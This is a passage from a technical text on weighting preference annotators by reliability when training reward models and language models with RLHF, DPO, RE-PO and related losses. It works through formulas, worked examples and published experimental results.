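*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% annotator outvotes two 70% annotators (1.69 together) but not three (2.54). A weighted vote of the 90% annotator and three 70% annotators is right 91.0% of the time. If their votes count equally and a coin toss breaks ties, the vote is right 84.7% of the time, less often than the 90% annotator alone.

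If annotators can also call a tie, one who guesses at random is right a third of the time and should still get a weight of 0. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) gives the weight for L possible answers as log((L − 1)p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy, provided all wrong answers are equally likely.

Huang and colleagues instead made each vote in RGPO proportional to the annotator's reliability. In the earlier example, where two annotators with scores of 0.8 disagreed with two with scores of 0.5, this gave the comparison a weight of 0.52. The three-answer formula would give the more reliable pair exactly three-quarters of the vote and the comparison a weight of 0.59, the same as a 3–1 split among equally reliable annotators.

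### Weights for a training loss

With Δ again the score of A minus the score of B, an annotator with accuracy p chooses A with the probability used earlier to value a label:

q = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·σ(Δ)

If the annotator chooses A, the loss that takes their mistakes into account is −log q. It pushes Δ upwards with a force of

(2p − 1)·σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / q

The ordinary loss, −log σ(Δ), exerts a force of 1 − σ(Δ). When the two responses have equal scores, σ(Δ) and q are both 1/2, so the force is (2p − 1)/2 for the reliability-adjusted loss and 1/2 for the ordinary loss. Multiplying the ordinary loss by 2p − 1 therefore gives each label the right force on close comparisons. Afzali and colleagues used the same factor for labels from their weak language model.

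| Accuracy | Weight in a vote, log(p/(1 − p)) | Weight in a training loss, 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |

Up to about 80% accuracy, the vote weight is a little more than twice the loss weight, so both formulas give annotators nearly the same relative influence. The formulas differ more for the best annotators. An increase in accuracy from 90% to 99% more than doubles the vote weight but raises the loss weight by less than a quarter, because even perfect annotators would disagree about close comparisons. If most annotators are between 60% and 80% accurate, as the agreement rates in RLHF projects suggest, choosing between the formulas matters less than measuring p well.

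A fixed weight of 2p − 1 is too high for labels that contradict a confident model. If the model scores B two points above A and an annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A, the exact loss implies a weight of 0.49, compared with the fixed weight of 0.80. For an annotator with 65% accuracy, the weight is 0.09 compared with 0.30. Losses that include p in the likelihood make this adjustment automatically, but they rely on the model's scores being right.

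### When annotators make the same mistakes

Both formulas assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose the three 70% annotators above always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all favour longer responses. Together they should get the weight of one such annotator, 0.85, but the formula gives them 2.54, so they overrule the 90% annotator whenever they disagree. The panel's accuracy drops from 91% to 70%, even though the developer knows each annotator's accuracy exactly.

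Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%, and the Dawid-Skene model lowered it to 70.7%.

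The result was similar on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known answers. The panel scored 92.7% with or without accuracy weights, while the best single judge scored 95.5%. Kohli also tried weights that account for correlations between judges. These closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than majority vote on another dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judge models were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

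Human annotators seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The estimate uses pooled answers rather than tracking individuals, so it can't detect a bias that two particular annotators share.

### Why the busiest annotator still dominates

Even when each label is weighted by reliability, an annotator's influence still depends on how many labels they supply. Suppose annotator A supplies 8,000 labels at 65% accuracy and annotator B supplies 500 at 92%. Under equal weighting, A has 16 times B's influence. With loss weights of 0.30 for A and 0.84 for B, their total weights are 2,400 and 420, so A still has 5.7 times B's influence.

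If all mistakes are independent, A should have most of the influence. On close comparisons, a label is worth (2p − 1)² perfect labels, so A's work is worth 720 perfect labels and B's is worth 353. Reducing A's influence further would waste information.

A's influence should be limited because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. If A slightly prefers confident-sounding answers, that preference affects all 8,000 labels and doesn't average out. Kohli's formula, applied to one annotator's labels instead of to judges, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the errors in any two of an annotator's labels have a correlation of 0.01, A's 8,000 labels are worth 99 independent ones and B's 500 are worth 83. Multiplying these by 0.30 and 0.84 gives totals of 30 and 70, so B should have more than twice A's influence. With a correlation of 0.001, they should have about equal influence.

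These correlations are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure because they depend on which qualities an annotator is biased about. Still, the example shows that even slight biases can justify limiting an annotator's volume when that person labels thousands of comparisons.

### Caps, equal totals and cutoffs

A developer who limits busy annotators relies more heavily on fewer labels, which makes the result noisier. Survey statisticians measure this cost with Leslie Kish's effective sample size. If every label has the same noise variance v, a weighted average has a variance of v·Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average has the same variance when it contains

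(Σw)² / Σw²

labels. Equal weights always give the highest value, because the formula assumes that all labels are equally noisy. This makes it too pessimistic about weights that favour better annotators. For close comparisons with independent mistakes, a better measure is

(Σ w(2p − 1))² / Σw²

which gives the number of perfect labels that would carry the same information. The table compares six ways of weighting A and B.

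| Rule | A's influence relative to B's | Kish's effective sample size | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 16 : 1 | 8,500 | 936 |
| Weights of 2p − 1 | 5.7 : 1 | 7,413 | 1,073 |
| The same weights, with 6,000 of A's labels discarded | 1.4 : 1 | 1,953 | 533 |
| The same weights, with all of A's labels kept at a quarter of their weight | 1.4 : 1 | 2,615 | 714 |
| Equal totals for A and B | 1 : 1 | 1,882 | 612 |
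| A dropped | 0 : 1 | 500 | 353 |

According to Kish's formula, weights of 2p − 1 reduce the effective sample size by 13%, but they increase the information by 15%. The formula also overstates the loss from giving A and B equal total weight. Compared with weighting every label equally, this reduces the effective sample size by 78% but the information by only 35%, which is still a large loss if A's mistakes are independent.

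The third and fourth rows both cap A at the influence of 2,000 labels. Discarding the extra labels loses more information than keeping all of A's labels at a lower weight, so a developer who has already paid for them should keep them. Dividing everyone's weights by the square root of their number of labels gives the same result here. Limiting the number of labels per person makes more sense before the work starts, because the developer can spend the savings on other annotators.

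Dividing each label's weight by its annotator's label count gives every annotator the same total weight, which is risky when some people have labelled very little. If a third annotator joins A and B with only five labels, each one counts 1,600 times as much as one of A's, and the effective sample size falls from 1,882 to 45. Dividing by the square root of the count is safer, and so is requiring a minimum number of labels.

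Dropping annotators below a cutoff is the simplest remedy, but it wastes the most information, because even an annotator who is right 65% of the time provides some weak evidence. When the test is short, small differences in score also determine who is dropped. If the cutoff is 75% on 20 gold items, a developer will reject 20% of annotators whose true accuracy is 80% and accept 42% of those whose true accuracy is 70%. Ghafouri and colleagues favour a graded approach that excludes answers that fail every consistency test and gives partly consistent ones a suitable weight.

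Cutoffs are nevertheless the best-documented practice at the large laboratories. When choosing annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, but did not automatically reject the others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this a "soft" rejection and cites it as evidence that OpenAI wanted annotators to extend the designers' judgement. A reliability weight based on the same test would also measure agreement with OpenAI's researchers.

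Rejecting annotators before the main work begins loses fewer labels than discarding their labels afterwards, since other people can do the work instead. That may be why OpenAI screened annotators even though its earlier summarisation team had found no benefit from leaving out weaker workers' labels. Anthropic's 2022 team used equal weights. Developers have since reported so little about their annotators that it is hard to tell whether any of them now uses caps or reliability weights.

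### Weights from short tests

So far p has been known, but developers have to estimate it. The log-odds formula works badly with estimates, because an annotator who gets ten out of ten gold items right receives an infinite weight and overrules everyone else. Li and Yu therefore prefer 2p − 1 for votes as well when p is uncertain. They prove that this weight minimises an upper bound on the error rate, and report that log-odds weights were usually less accurate on real data.

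Berend and Kontorovich simulated votes by five annotators to find out how many test questions each annotator must answer before log-odds weights beat linear ones. When the annotators' true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it took about 60 questions. When they chose the accuracies least favorable to linear weights, it took about 13. They conjecture that, if the true accuracies are known, linear weights are never more than 6.25 percentage points less accurate than log-odds weights.

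They also derived a guarantee for log-odds weights based on test scores, but it is too weak to be much use. To keep the chance of a wrong decision below 5%, five annotators would each have to answer about 10,000 test questions, and even then the guarantee applies only if their scores are high enough.

A better solution is to pull each score towards the group average, an adjustment called shrinkage. The developer starts with a Beta distribution, which describes how true accuracies vary across the group and has two parameters, α and β. Like the imaginary labels added before EM, they act as α right answers and β wrong ones that every annotator starts with. After k right answers out of m, the estimate is

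(α + k) / (α + β + m)

If true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, α is 14 and β is 6. The table shows how these values change four test results.

| Test result | Raw accuracy | Estimate after shrinkage | Vote weight, raw and shrunk | Loss weight, raw and shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 80% | infinite, 1.39 | 1.00, 0.60 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 77% | 2.20, 1.19 | 0.80, 0.53 |
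| 180 of 200 | 90% | 88% | 2.20, 2.01 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| 2 of 6 | 33% | 62% | −0.69, 0.47 | −0.33, 0.23 |

Two annotators with raw scores of 90% end up with different weights because one answered 20 times as many questions. Shrinkage is especially useful for very low scores, as the last row shows. Without it, a score of 2 out of 6 would make the annotator's votes count for the opposite response. Shrinkage would raise MultiPref's lowest reliability scores the most, since they came mainly from people with few labels.

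Berend and Kontorovich prove that the log-odds of the shrunk estimate, log((α + k)/(β + m − k)), is the best possible vote weight if the Beta distribution is right. In their simulation with evenly spread accuracies, this weight beat both other formulas at every test length.

To choose α and β, the developer has to separate real differences between annotators from luck. Suppose scores on a 20-item test average 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points, or a variance of about 0.02. Luck accounts for about 0.01 of this. The remaining 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points in true accuracy, as in the table. If crowd workers and experts differ in average accuracy, each group needs its own distribution.

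Errors in the gold labels make annotators look more alike, and shrinkage doesn't correct this. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies the same problem in log-odds voting, where the people who assess the experts also make mistakes. If a fifth of the gold labels are wrong, a 90% annotator appears right 74% of the time and a 70% annotator 62%. Their vote weights fall from 2.20 and 0.85 to 1.05 and 0.49, so the better annotator loses much of their advantage. A longer test would not help, but a developer who can estimate the share of wrong gold labels can correct the scores.

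### A separate weight for each subject

An annotator may judge code well and medical advice badly. Suppose one is right on 90% of coding comparisons and 60% of medical ones, and labels 100 of each. Their overall accuracy is 75%, which gives every label a weight of 0.50. With separate weights of 0.80 for coding and 0.20 for medicine, the 200 labels are worth 68 perfect ones, compared with 50 with equal weights.

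Li and Yu simulated annotators of this kind. One group was right 90% of the time on one set of items and 60% on another, and a second group was right 50% and 70% on the same sets. None of the methods they tested accounted for these differences. The best one starts from the majority vote, measures how often each annotator agrees with it, takes a new vote with weights of 2p − 1, and repeats. It made fewer mistakes than EM or a log-odds version of the same procedure, so linear weights may also be safer when a single accuracy figure is used for annotators whose accuracy varies by subject.

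Li and Yu saw a similar pattern in real data. Seventeen workers judged whether each of 159 photographs of faces showed a Duchenne smile, a type often associated with real enjoyment. The workers' average accuracy was 65%, and EM did worse than a majority vote. Li and Yu attribute this mainly to workers having opposite strengths, with some good at the images that others were bad at, and vice versa. Their own procedure had the lowest error rate once most of the labels were available.

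Measuring accuracy by subject takes many more gold items, since a 100-item test covering ten subjects has only ten on each. Shrinkage helps here too, if the developer pulls each subject score towards the annotator's overall accuracy. Suppose an annotator is right about 80% of the time overall, and the developer gives that figure the weight of 20 test items, 16 right and 4 wrong. If the annotator gets 3 of 8 medical items right, the medical estimate is 19/28, or 68%, and the loss weight is 0.36. If they get 19 of 20 coding items right, the coding estimate is 35/40, or 88%, and the loss weight is 0.75.

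Subject scores are even more useful for deciding who labels what. In the first example, the annotator's 100 medical labels were worth only 4 perfect ones, no matter how the developer weighted them. For the same comparisons, 100 labels from someone who is right on 90% of medical comparisons would have been worth 64.

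## Putting annotator reliability into the training loss

A weight of 2p − 1 gives annotators the right influence on close comparisons. As training continues, the model gives the two responses in many comparisons very different scores, and some labels contradict those scores. The influence of those labels depends on where reliability enters the loss.

### Three losses for the same label

Let Δ be the score of the response that the annotator chose minus the score of the other one. Developers can adjust the loss for that label in three ways:

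- *Multiplied loss:* −w log σ(Δ). The ordinary loss is multiplied by a fixed weight w, as in RGPO, although Huang and colleagues set w for each comparison rather than for each annotator.
- *Flip model:* −log[η σ(Δ) + (1 − η) σ(−Δ)]. This is the loss used earlier to derive the weight 2p − 1, with η for the annotator's accuracy. A mistake flips the true preference.
- *Trust parameter:* −log σ(αΔ). The annotator sees the reward gap shrunk by a factor α, so a less reliable annotator finds every comparison closer than it is.

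The forces with which these losses push Δ upwards are, in the same order:

- w σ(−Δ)
- (2η − 1) σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) / [η σ(Δ) + (1 − η) σ(−Δ)]
- α σ(−αΔ)

With w = 0.8, η = 0.9 and α = 0.8, all three losses have a gradient of magnitude 0.40 with respect to the score difference when the responses have equal scores.

| Reward gap Δ | Model's probability for the label | Ordinary loss | Multiplied | Flip model | Trust parameter |
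|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Under the flip model, the force weakens when the model gives a label a very low probability, because the loss accounts for possible annotator mistakes. At Δ = −3, the model's odds in favour of the label are about 1 to 20. A label from an annotator with η = 0.9 multiplies these odds by 9, which makes the label 31% likely to be correct. The force is this probability minus the model's own 5%, or 0.26. It peaks at 0.50 when the model gives the label a 25% chance, then falls towards zero as the disagreement widens. The loss never exceeds −log(1 − η), or 2.30 here, while the other two losses keep growing.

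The flip model and the trust parameter describe different kinds of mistake. If the model being trained gives one answer a 95% chance of being better, the flip model predicts that this annotator will choose the other answer 14% of the time, and the trust parameter predicts 8%. The flip model suits an annotator who misclicks or loses concentration, which can happen on any comparison, while the trust parameter suits one who misses small differences but rarely gets an obvious comparison wrong.

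The multiplied loss does not model mistakes. If every annotator has the same weight, the multiplication only changes the size of the training steps. Suppose perfect annotators would choose response A 75% of the time. Annotators who are right 80% of the time would choose it 65% of the time. Training with either the ordinary or the multiplied loss produces a reward gap of 0.62, which corresponds to 65%. The flip model recovers the correct gap of 1.10 if the developer knows η. Both gaps put A ahead, but the smaller one pushes the language model less strongly toward A.

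### Correct labels that the model disbelieves

If most annotators share a misconception and the reward model has learned it, the flip model treats a specialist's correction like a misclick. At Δ = −3, a correct label from an annotator with η = 0.9 produces a gradient about a third as large as it would under the multiplied loss. If η is 0.6, the gradient is 0.02 instead of 0.19.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) makes the same objection to Dr.DPO, which reduces the weight of any label with a high loss, regardless of which annotator gave it. A correct label on a difficult comparison can also have a high loss. If the model has fitted false labels planted by an attacker, the correct labels that contradict them have high losses, so Dr.DPO reduces their weight.

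Under the flip model, an isolated correction has little effect, but repeated corrections can succeed. If several reliable annotators correct the same misconception on similar comparisons, their small updates raise Δ, and the gradient grows until Δ reaches about −1.1. When a reliable annotator's label strongly conflicts with the model's predictions, a developer could send it to an expert before reducing its influence, since these labels include both the worst mistakes and the most useful corrections.

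### One error rate for everyone

Several losses correct for mistakes without knowing who made them. They assume that every label is wrong with the same probability ε. The simplest is label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO:

(1 − ε)·[−log σ(Δ)] + ε·[−log σ(−Δ)]

With ε = 0.1, label smoothing treats each label as 90% support for the chosen response and 10% for the other. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the label smoothing loss as an upper bound on the flip model's loss. The bound is loose when the model being trained gives a label low probability, and in those cases label smoothing still pushes the model strongly toward the label.

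*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) objects that label smoothing distorts the learned preferences, and proposes a different loss, rDPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

{(1 − ε)·[−log σ(Δ)] − ε·[−log σ(−Δ)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The minus sign makes the errors cancel on average. If a randomly chosen share ε of the labels is wrong, the expected value of this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels.

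*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the force of each loss. The table applies them with ε = 0.1. The last column shows what a model trained with each loss learns about a comparison where perfect annotators would choose A 75% of the time and real annotators choose it 70% of the time.

| Loss | Force at Δ = 3 | At Δ = 0 | At Δ = −3 | Learned preference for A |
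|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 70% |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 66% |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 75% |
| Flip model | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 75% |

Label smoothing moves the learned preference in the wrong direction, from 70% to 66%. It does keep the model from becoming too certain, by pushing Δ back down once the model gives a label more than a 90% chance. rDPO gets the average right, but it pushes hardest on the labels most likely to be wrong and relies on other labels to cancel their effect. It also never stops pushing, so a model that can memorise its training data may keep widening the gaps.

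A developer could replace ε with each annotator's own error rate, but rDPO would then need a second correction. At Δ = 0, a label from an annotator who is wrong 40% of the time would push with a force of 2.5, four times that of a label from an annotator who is wrong 10% of the time. Multiplying each loss by (1 − 2ε)² changes the forces to 0.10 and 0.40, respectively, in line with the flip model. At ε = 0.5, labels contain no information and the rDPO formula divides by zero.

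Most of the evidence for these losses comes from data that researchers deliberately corrupted. In *CompassDPO* (2026), which covers safety training, randomly reversing 10–30% of the labels made every method worse. Label smoothing and rDPO slowed the decline, and Dr.DPO did better than either, though not as well as the paper's own method.

Xu and colleagues used the flip model with an error rate that depends on the comparison, estimated from features such as response length. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after reversing some of its labels, and measured how often the result beat the model before preference training:

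| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | Flip model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |

The test favoured the flip model because Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse with a logistic formula based on features of the responses, and their method uses the same kind of formula to find errors. The method predicted the original labels with 78.8% accuracy when a fifth of them were reversed and 78.9% when two-fifths were, which suggests that it had largely learned the rule for reversing them. Human mistakes are probably harder to predict.

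Simple corrections can still help a great deal when some labels are reversed. On another dataset, HH_Golden, reversing 10% of the labels cut a small model's win rate under ordinary DPO from 87% to 34%. With the same reversed labels, the win rate was 57% with label smoothing and 83% with rDPO.

### RE-PO, step by step

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, gives each annotator a separate η and learns it during training. It uses the same probability formula as Crowd-BT, with scores from the language model being trained. For each batch of labels, it does the following:

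1. *Posterior.* It calculates the probability that each label is correct. If the model gives the label a chance p, the posterior is c = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]. When p is 30%, a label from an annotator with η = 0.9 has a posterior of 0.79, and one from an annotator with η = 0.6 has a posterior of 0.39.
2. *Weighted update.* It trains the model on both possible answers, with a weight of c on the recorded label and 1 − c on its opposite. The loss is −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)].
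3. *Moving average.* It moves each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average posterior of their labels in the batch. If an annotator with η = 0.9 has two labels with posteriors of 0.79 and 0.31, the average is 0.55 and the new η is 0.865.

The second step is label smoothing with a separate amount for each label. It pushes Δ upwards with a force of c − p, the same as in the flip model. In the 30% example, the forces are 0.49 and 0.09, compared with 0.70 under the ordinary loss.

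Cao and colleagues say that when c approaches 0, the second term dominates and turns the update towards the opposite answer. But if the annotator's η is above 0.5, c is always higher than p, so the label still pushes the model weakly towards the labelled answer. The model moves towards the opposite answer only if other labels pull it there or the annotator's η falls below 0.5.

If an annotator has only six labels, the moving average updates η at most six times in one pass through the data, and more than half of the starting value remains. This protects against extreme estimates for occasional annotators, much as shrinkage does. For a busy annotator, old batches lose weight, so even after thousands of labels the estimate is never more precise than a simple average over about 19 batches.

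RE-PO also works with other losses, but it can change them in the process. It turns any loss L into a probability by comparing its values for the two possible answers:

p = σ(L(opposite label) − L(recorded label))

For DPO, this gives back σ(Δ). IPO's loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the reward gap before DPO multiplies it by β. Reversing the preference changes the sign of h, and subtracting the original loss from the reversed one leaves 2h/β, so RE-PO's version of IPO is its version of DPO with a different scale. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that for losses of this kind, the new objective can differ from the original. An improvement over ordinary IPO may therefore come partly from the change of loss.

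### When RE-PO recovers the true reliability

Cao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, repeating the posterior and averaging steps takes each η to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. A perfectly calibrated model's probabilities equal those of annotators who make no mistakes. The model must also favour one response over the other in at least some comparisons. Under these conditions, the average log-likelihood of an annotator's labels has a single peak as η varies, at the true value.

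The reliability estimates are accurate only if the model is well calibrated. Suppose annotators who make no mistakes would choose A 80% of the time, and a real annotator has a reliability of 0.9. The real annotator chooses A 74% of the time. A model that gives A an 80% chance yields the correct estimate of 0.9. One that gives A a 95% chance yields 0.77, because disagreement on a fairly close comparison is counted as annotator error. One that gives A a 70% chance yields 1, because the annotator chooses A even more often than the model predicts.

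With DPO, the model is normally identical to the reference model when training starts, so every Δ is 0 and every posterior equals η. The labels provide no information about the annotators until the model has learned from those same labels. Cao and colleagues argue that badly misaligned starting models are a limited concern because their training starts from instruction-tuned models that already show good preferences. This is only weak reassurance for DPO, since those preferences don't affect the first posteriors.

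They checked the theorem with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and labels from UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4o's judgements as the truth. As they reversed more of an annotator's labels, the estimated reliability stayed close to the true value. In the test with two annotators, each had a copy of the same dataset. They added extra errors only to the second copy, so every label they reversed had an unaltered counterpart in the training data. Real annotators mostly label different comparisons, and their mistakes are not random.

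### What RE-PO added to the final models

Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments on UltraFeedback prompts with two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They combined RE-PO with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, a method that adds a term rewarding the model for making the chosen response more probable. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and loss | Ordinary | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
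|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral, CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, SimPO | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO scored higher than the ordinary loss in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Label smoothing raised the score in four cases and lowered it in four, but it beat RE-PO in two. rDPO scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO with Mistral (28.1%) and clearly lower with Llama (37.3%).

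These results don't test annotator weighting, because the training data don't record who gave each label. The researchers treated all labels as the work of one virtual annotator, so η was a single reliability value for the whole dataset. They justify this by noting that a mixed group can be described by its average reliability. The average is correct for the group, but it hides the differences between annotators that weighting is meant to use. If half the labels come from annotators with η = 0.9 and half from annotators with η = 0.6, the average is 0.75. A label that the model gives a 30% chance then has a posterior of 0.56, whichever group it came from. With separate values of η, the posterior would be 0.79 for a label from the first group and 0.39 for one from the second.

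Only the MultiPref experiments gave each of the 227 annotators a separate η:

| Model and automatic judge | Ordinary DPO | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard judge | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama, DeepSeek judge | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral, standard judge | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral, DeepSeek judge | 30.2% | 32.9% |

The gain of 4.4 points with Llama is larger than the 2.75 points that RGPO added for the same model and dataset. A second judge found similar gains, so they aren't specific to one judge. But they don't show that knowing which annotator gave each label helped. RE-PO had added 7.0 points to DPO with Mistral and 3.3 with Llama when it used one virtual annotator, compared with 3.0 and 4.4 when it used separate annotators. Because the datasets differ, the fair test would be a MultiPref run in which all annotators share one η, which Cao and colleagues did not report.

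The learned reliabilities also depended somewhat on the starting value. Most were close to 1, with a tail of much lower scores, and higher starting values moved the main group closer to 1. But Huang and colleagues estimated a mean reliability of 0.646 for the same people. The estimates differ partly because the flip model doesn't count disagreement on close comparisons as a mistake, while RGPO's score includes recognising ties. The model may also learn to agree with labels just because it has trained on them, which would raise everyone's score.

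### Sensitivity to the starting reliability

Performance depended on the starting value too. Cao and colleagues tried four with DPO and Mistral on the UltraFeedback data:

| Starting η | Length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 31.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.90 | 35.5% | 33.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 12.4% |
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 32.0% | 11.8% |
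| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 28.6% | – |

Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 give practically equal gains, between 2.4 and 2.9 points, while 0.9 gives 7.0. Cao and colleagues conclude that 0.9 best balances trusting the labels too much against trusting them too little, but if that were the reason, 0.75 should do better than 0.55. An isolated peak like this could easily be luck. Since the main experiments use the value that scored best, 7.0 points is probably too high an estimate of the gain, and 2.4 to 2.9 is safer.

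The speed of the moving average also mattered. With much slower updates, the ordinary win rate fell to 27–28%, below that of DPO without RE-PO, although the length-controlled win rate stayed above DPO's. A developer would therefore have to tune both settings on separate test data. RE-PO lengthened training by only about 11% on average, but by 32–40% with SimPO.

### Trust that can turn negative

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the trust parameter in TriTrust-PBRL, a method designed for robot control, where an annotator compares two recordings of a robot's movements. The method learns a reward model and each annotator's α together, starting every α at 0.01.

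Each label changes the annotator's α in proportion to Δ·σ(−αΔ), which is about half of Δ when α is near 0. At that point, a label raises α by about the learning rate if the reward model scores the chosen recording two points higher than the other, and lowers it by the same amount if the score is two points lower. Random guesses raise and lower α equally, so a guessing annotator's α stays near 0. If an annotator consistently picks the worse recording, their α becomes negative, and the loss treats each of their labels as a preference for the other recording.

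The flip model can also reverse a label's effect, an ability that Hosseini and colleagues describe as unique among robust methods in their field. When η is below 0.5, the factor 2η − 1 is negative, so the label pushes the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

The basic loss needed three changes to train stably. Trust values tended to grow until the gradients vanished, so the researchers used a tanh function to keep them between −1 and 1. They also divided all the values by the largest absolute value, so that at least one annotator always had full influence. Finally, they multiplied each annotator's loss by a weight proportional to the absolute value of that annotator's trust. Trust then counts twice, so on close comparisons an annotator with half the trust of another has a quarter of the influence. The best weight on these comparisons is proportional to 2p − 1, so squaring it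 gives moderately reliable annotators too little influence.

As with Dawid-Skene estimates, the labels alone aren't enough to identify the honest annotators. Hosseini and colleagues prove that reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. TriTrust-PBRL gives every annotator a small positive trust at the start, which favours the majority.

### How many bad annotators it tolerates

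Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers who compare pairs of movements. A reliable teacher follows the task's true reward, an adversarial one always gives the opposite answer, and a noisy one answers at random. No two teachers judged the same pair. They averaged the results over ten runs and compared them with those of PEBBLE, which weights all teachers equally, and of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

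TriTrust-PBRL performed almost as well as the agent with the true reward on two tasks, opening a door and sweeping an object into a target area, when one in four teachers was adversarial. PEBBLE failed to learn the sweeping task. On a third task, making a simulated cheetah run, TriTrust-PBRL did better than the other preference-based methods but worse than the true-reward agent. Its trust values on that task had not settled by the end of training.

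Learned trust made less difference when the fourth teacher answered at random. On the sweeping task, a method that filters out suspicious labels without knowing who gave them did about as well as learned trust for much of training. On the cheetah task, all the preference-based methods performed similarly. Random errors partly cancel even under equal weighting, so identifying which teacher made them matters less.

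The researchers tested the method's limits on a walking task with five teachers and between 500 and 10,000 comparisons. The method could recover from one adversarial teacher, and from two if the other three were reliable, but it generally needed more comparisons as the share of reliable teachers fell. It became unstable when reliable teachers did not outnumber adversarial ones, and extra comparisons did not fix this. Random teachers did less damage. With two reliable teachers and three random ones, performance was moderate at 500 to 1,000 comparisons and high at 10,000.

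In some mixed groups, performance rose sharply at 5,000 comparisons and fell again at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model led the robot to produce less useful behaviour for the teachers to compare. Training on a fixed set of preference labels avoids this problem.

Inversion looks more useful in tests with simulated adversaries than it would be with ordinary annotators. A teacher who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, so if one teacher in four is always wrong, inverting that teacher's labels recovers a quarter of the data. A more realistic annotator is right 35% of the time, and each of their inverted labels is worth only 0.09 perfect ones on a close comparison. Inversion would still help with someone who misread the instructions and always marked the worse response, but a developer could find that person with a few gold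 items. The method would also invert the labels of a group that consistently wants the assistant to behave differently. Hosseini and colleagues note that such differences arise naturally with language models, whereas most robot tasks have one agreed goal.

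## Learning the weights from a small set of expert labels

The methods described so far estimate each annotator's reliability and derive a weight from it. A developer can instead search for the weights that make a model trained on the large, mixed dataset best predict a small set of expert labels. Researchers call this data reweighting or dataweighting. It needs no record of who gave each label, and one label per comparison is enough. Because the expert labels come from outside the main dataset, it can also work when most annotators make the same mistake.

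### One optimisation inside another

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, describe two nested optimisations. The inner one is ordinary training, with a weight wᵢ on each label:

θ*(w) = the parameters θ that minimise Σ wᵢ·ℓᵢ(θ)

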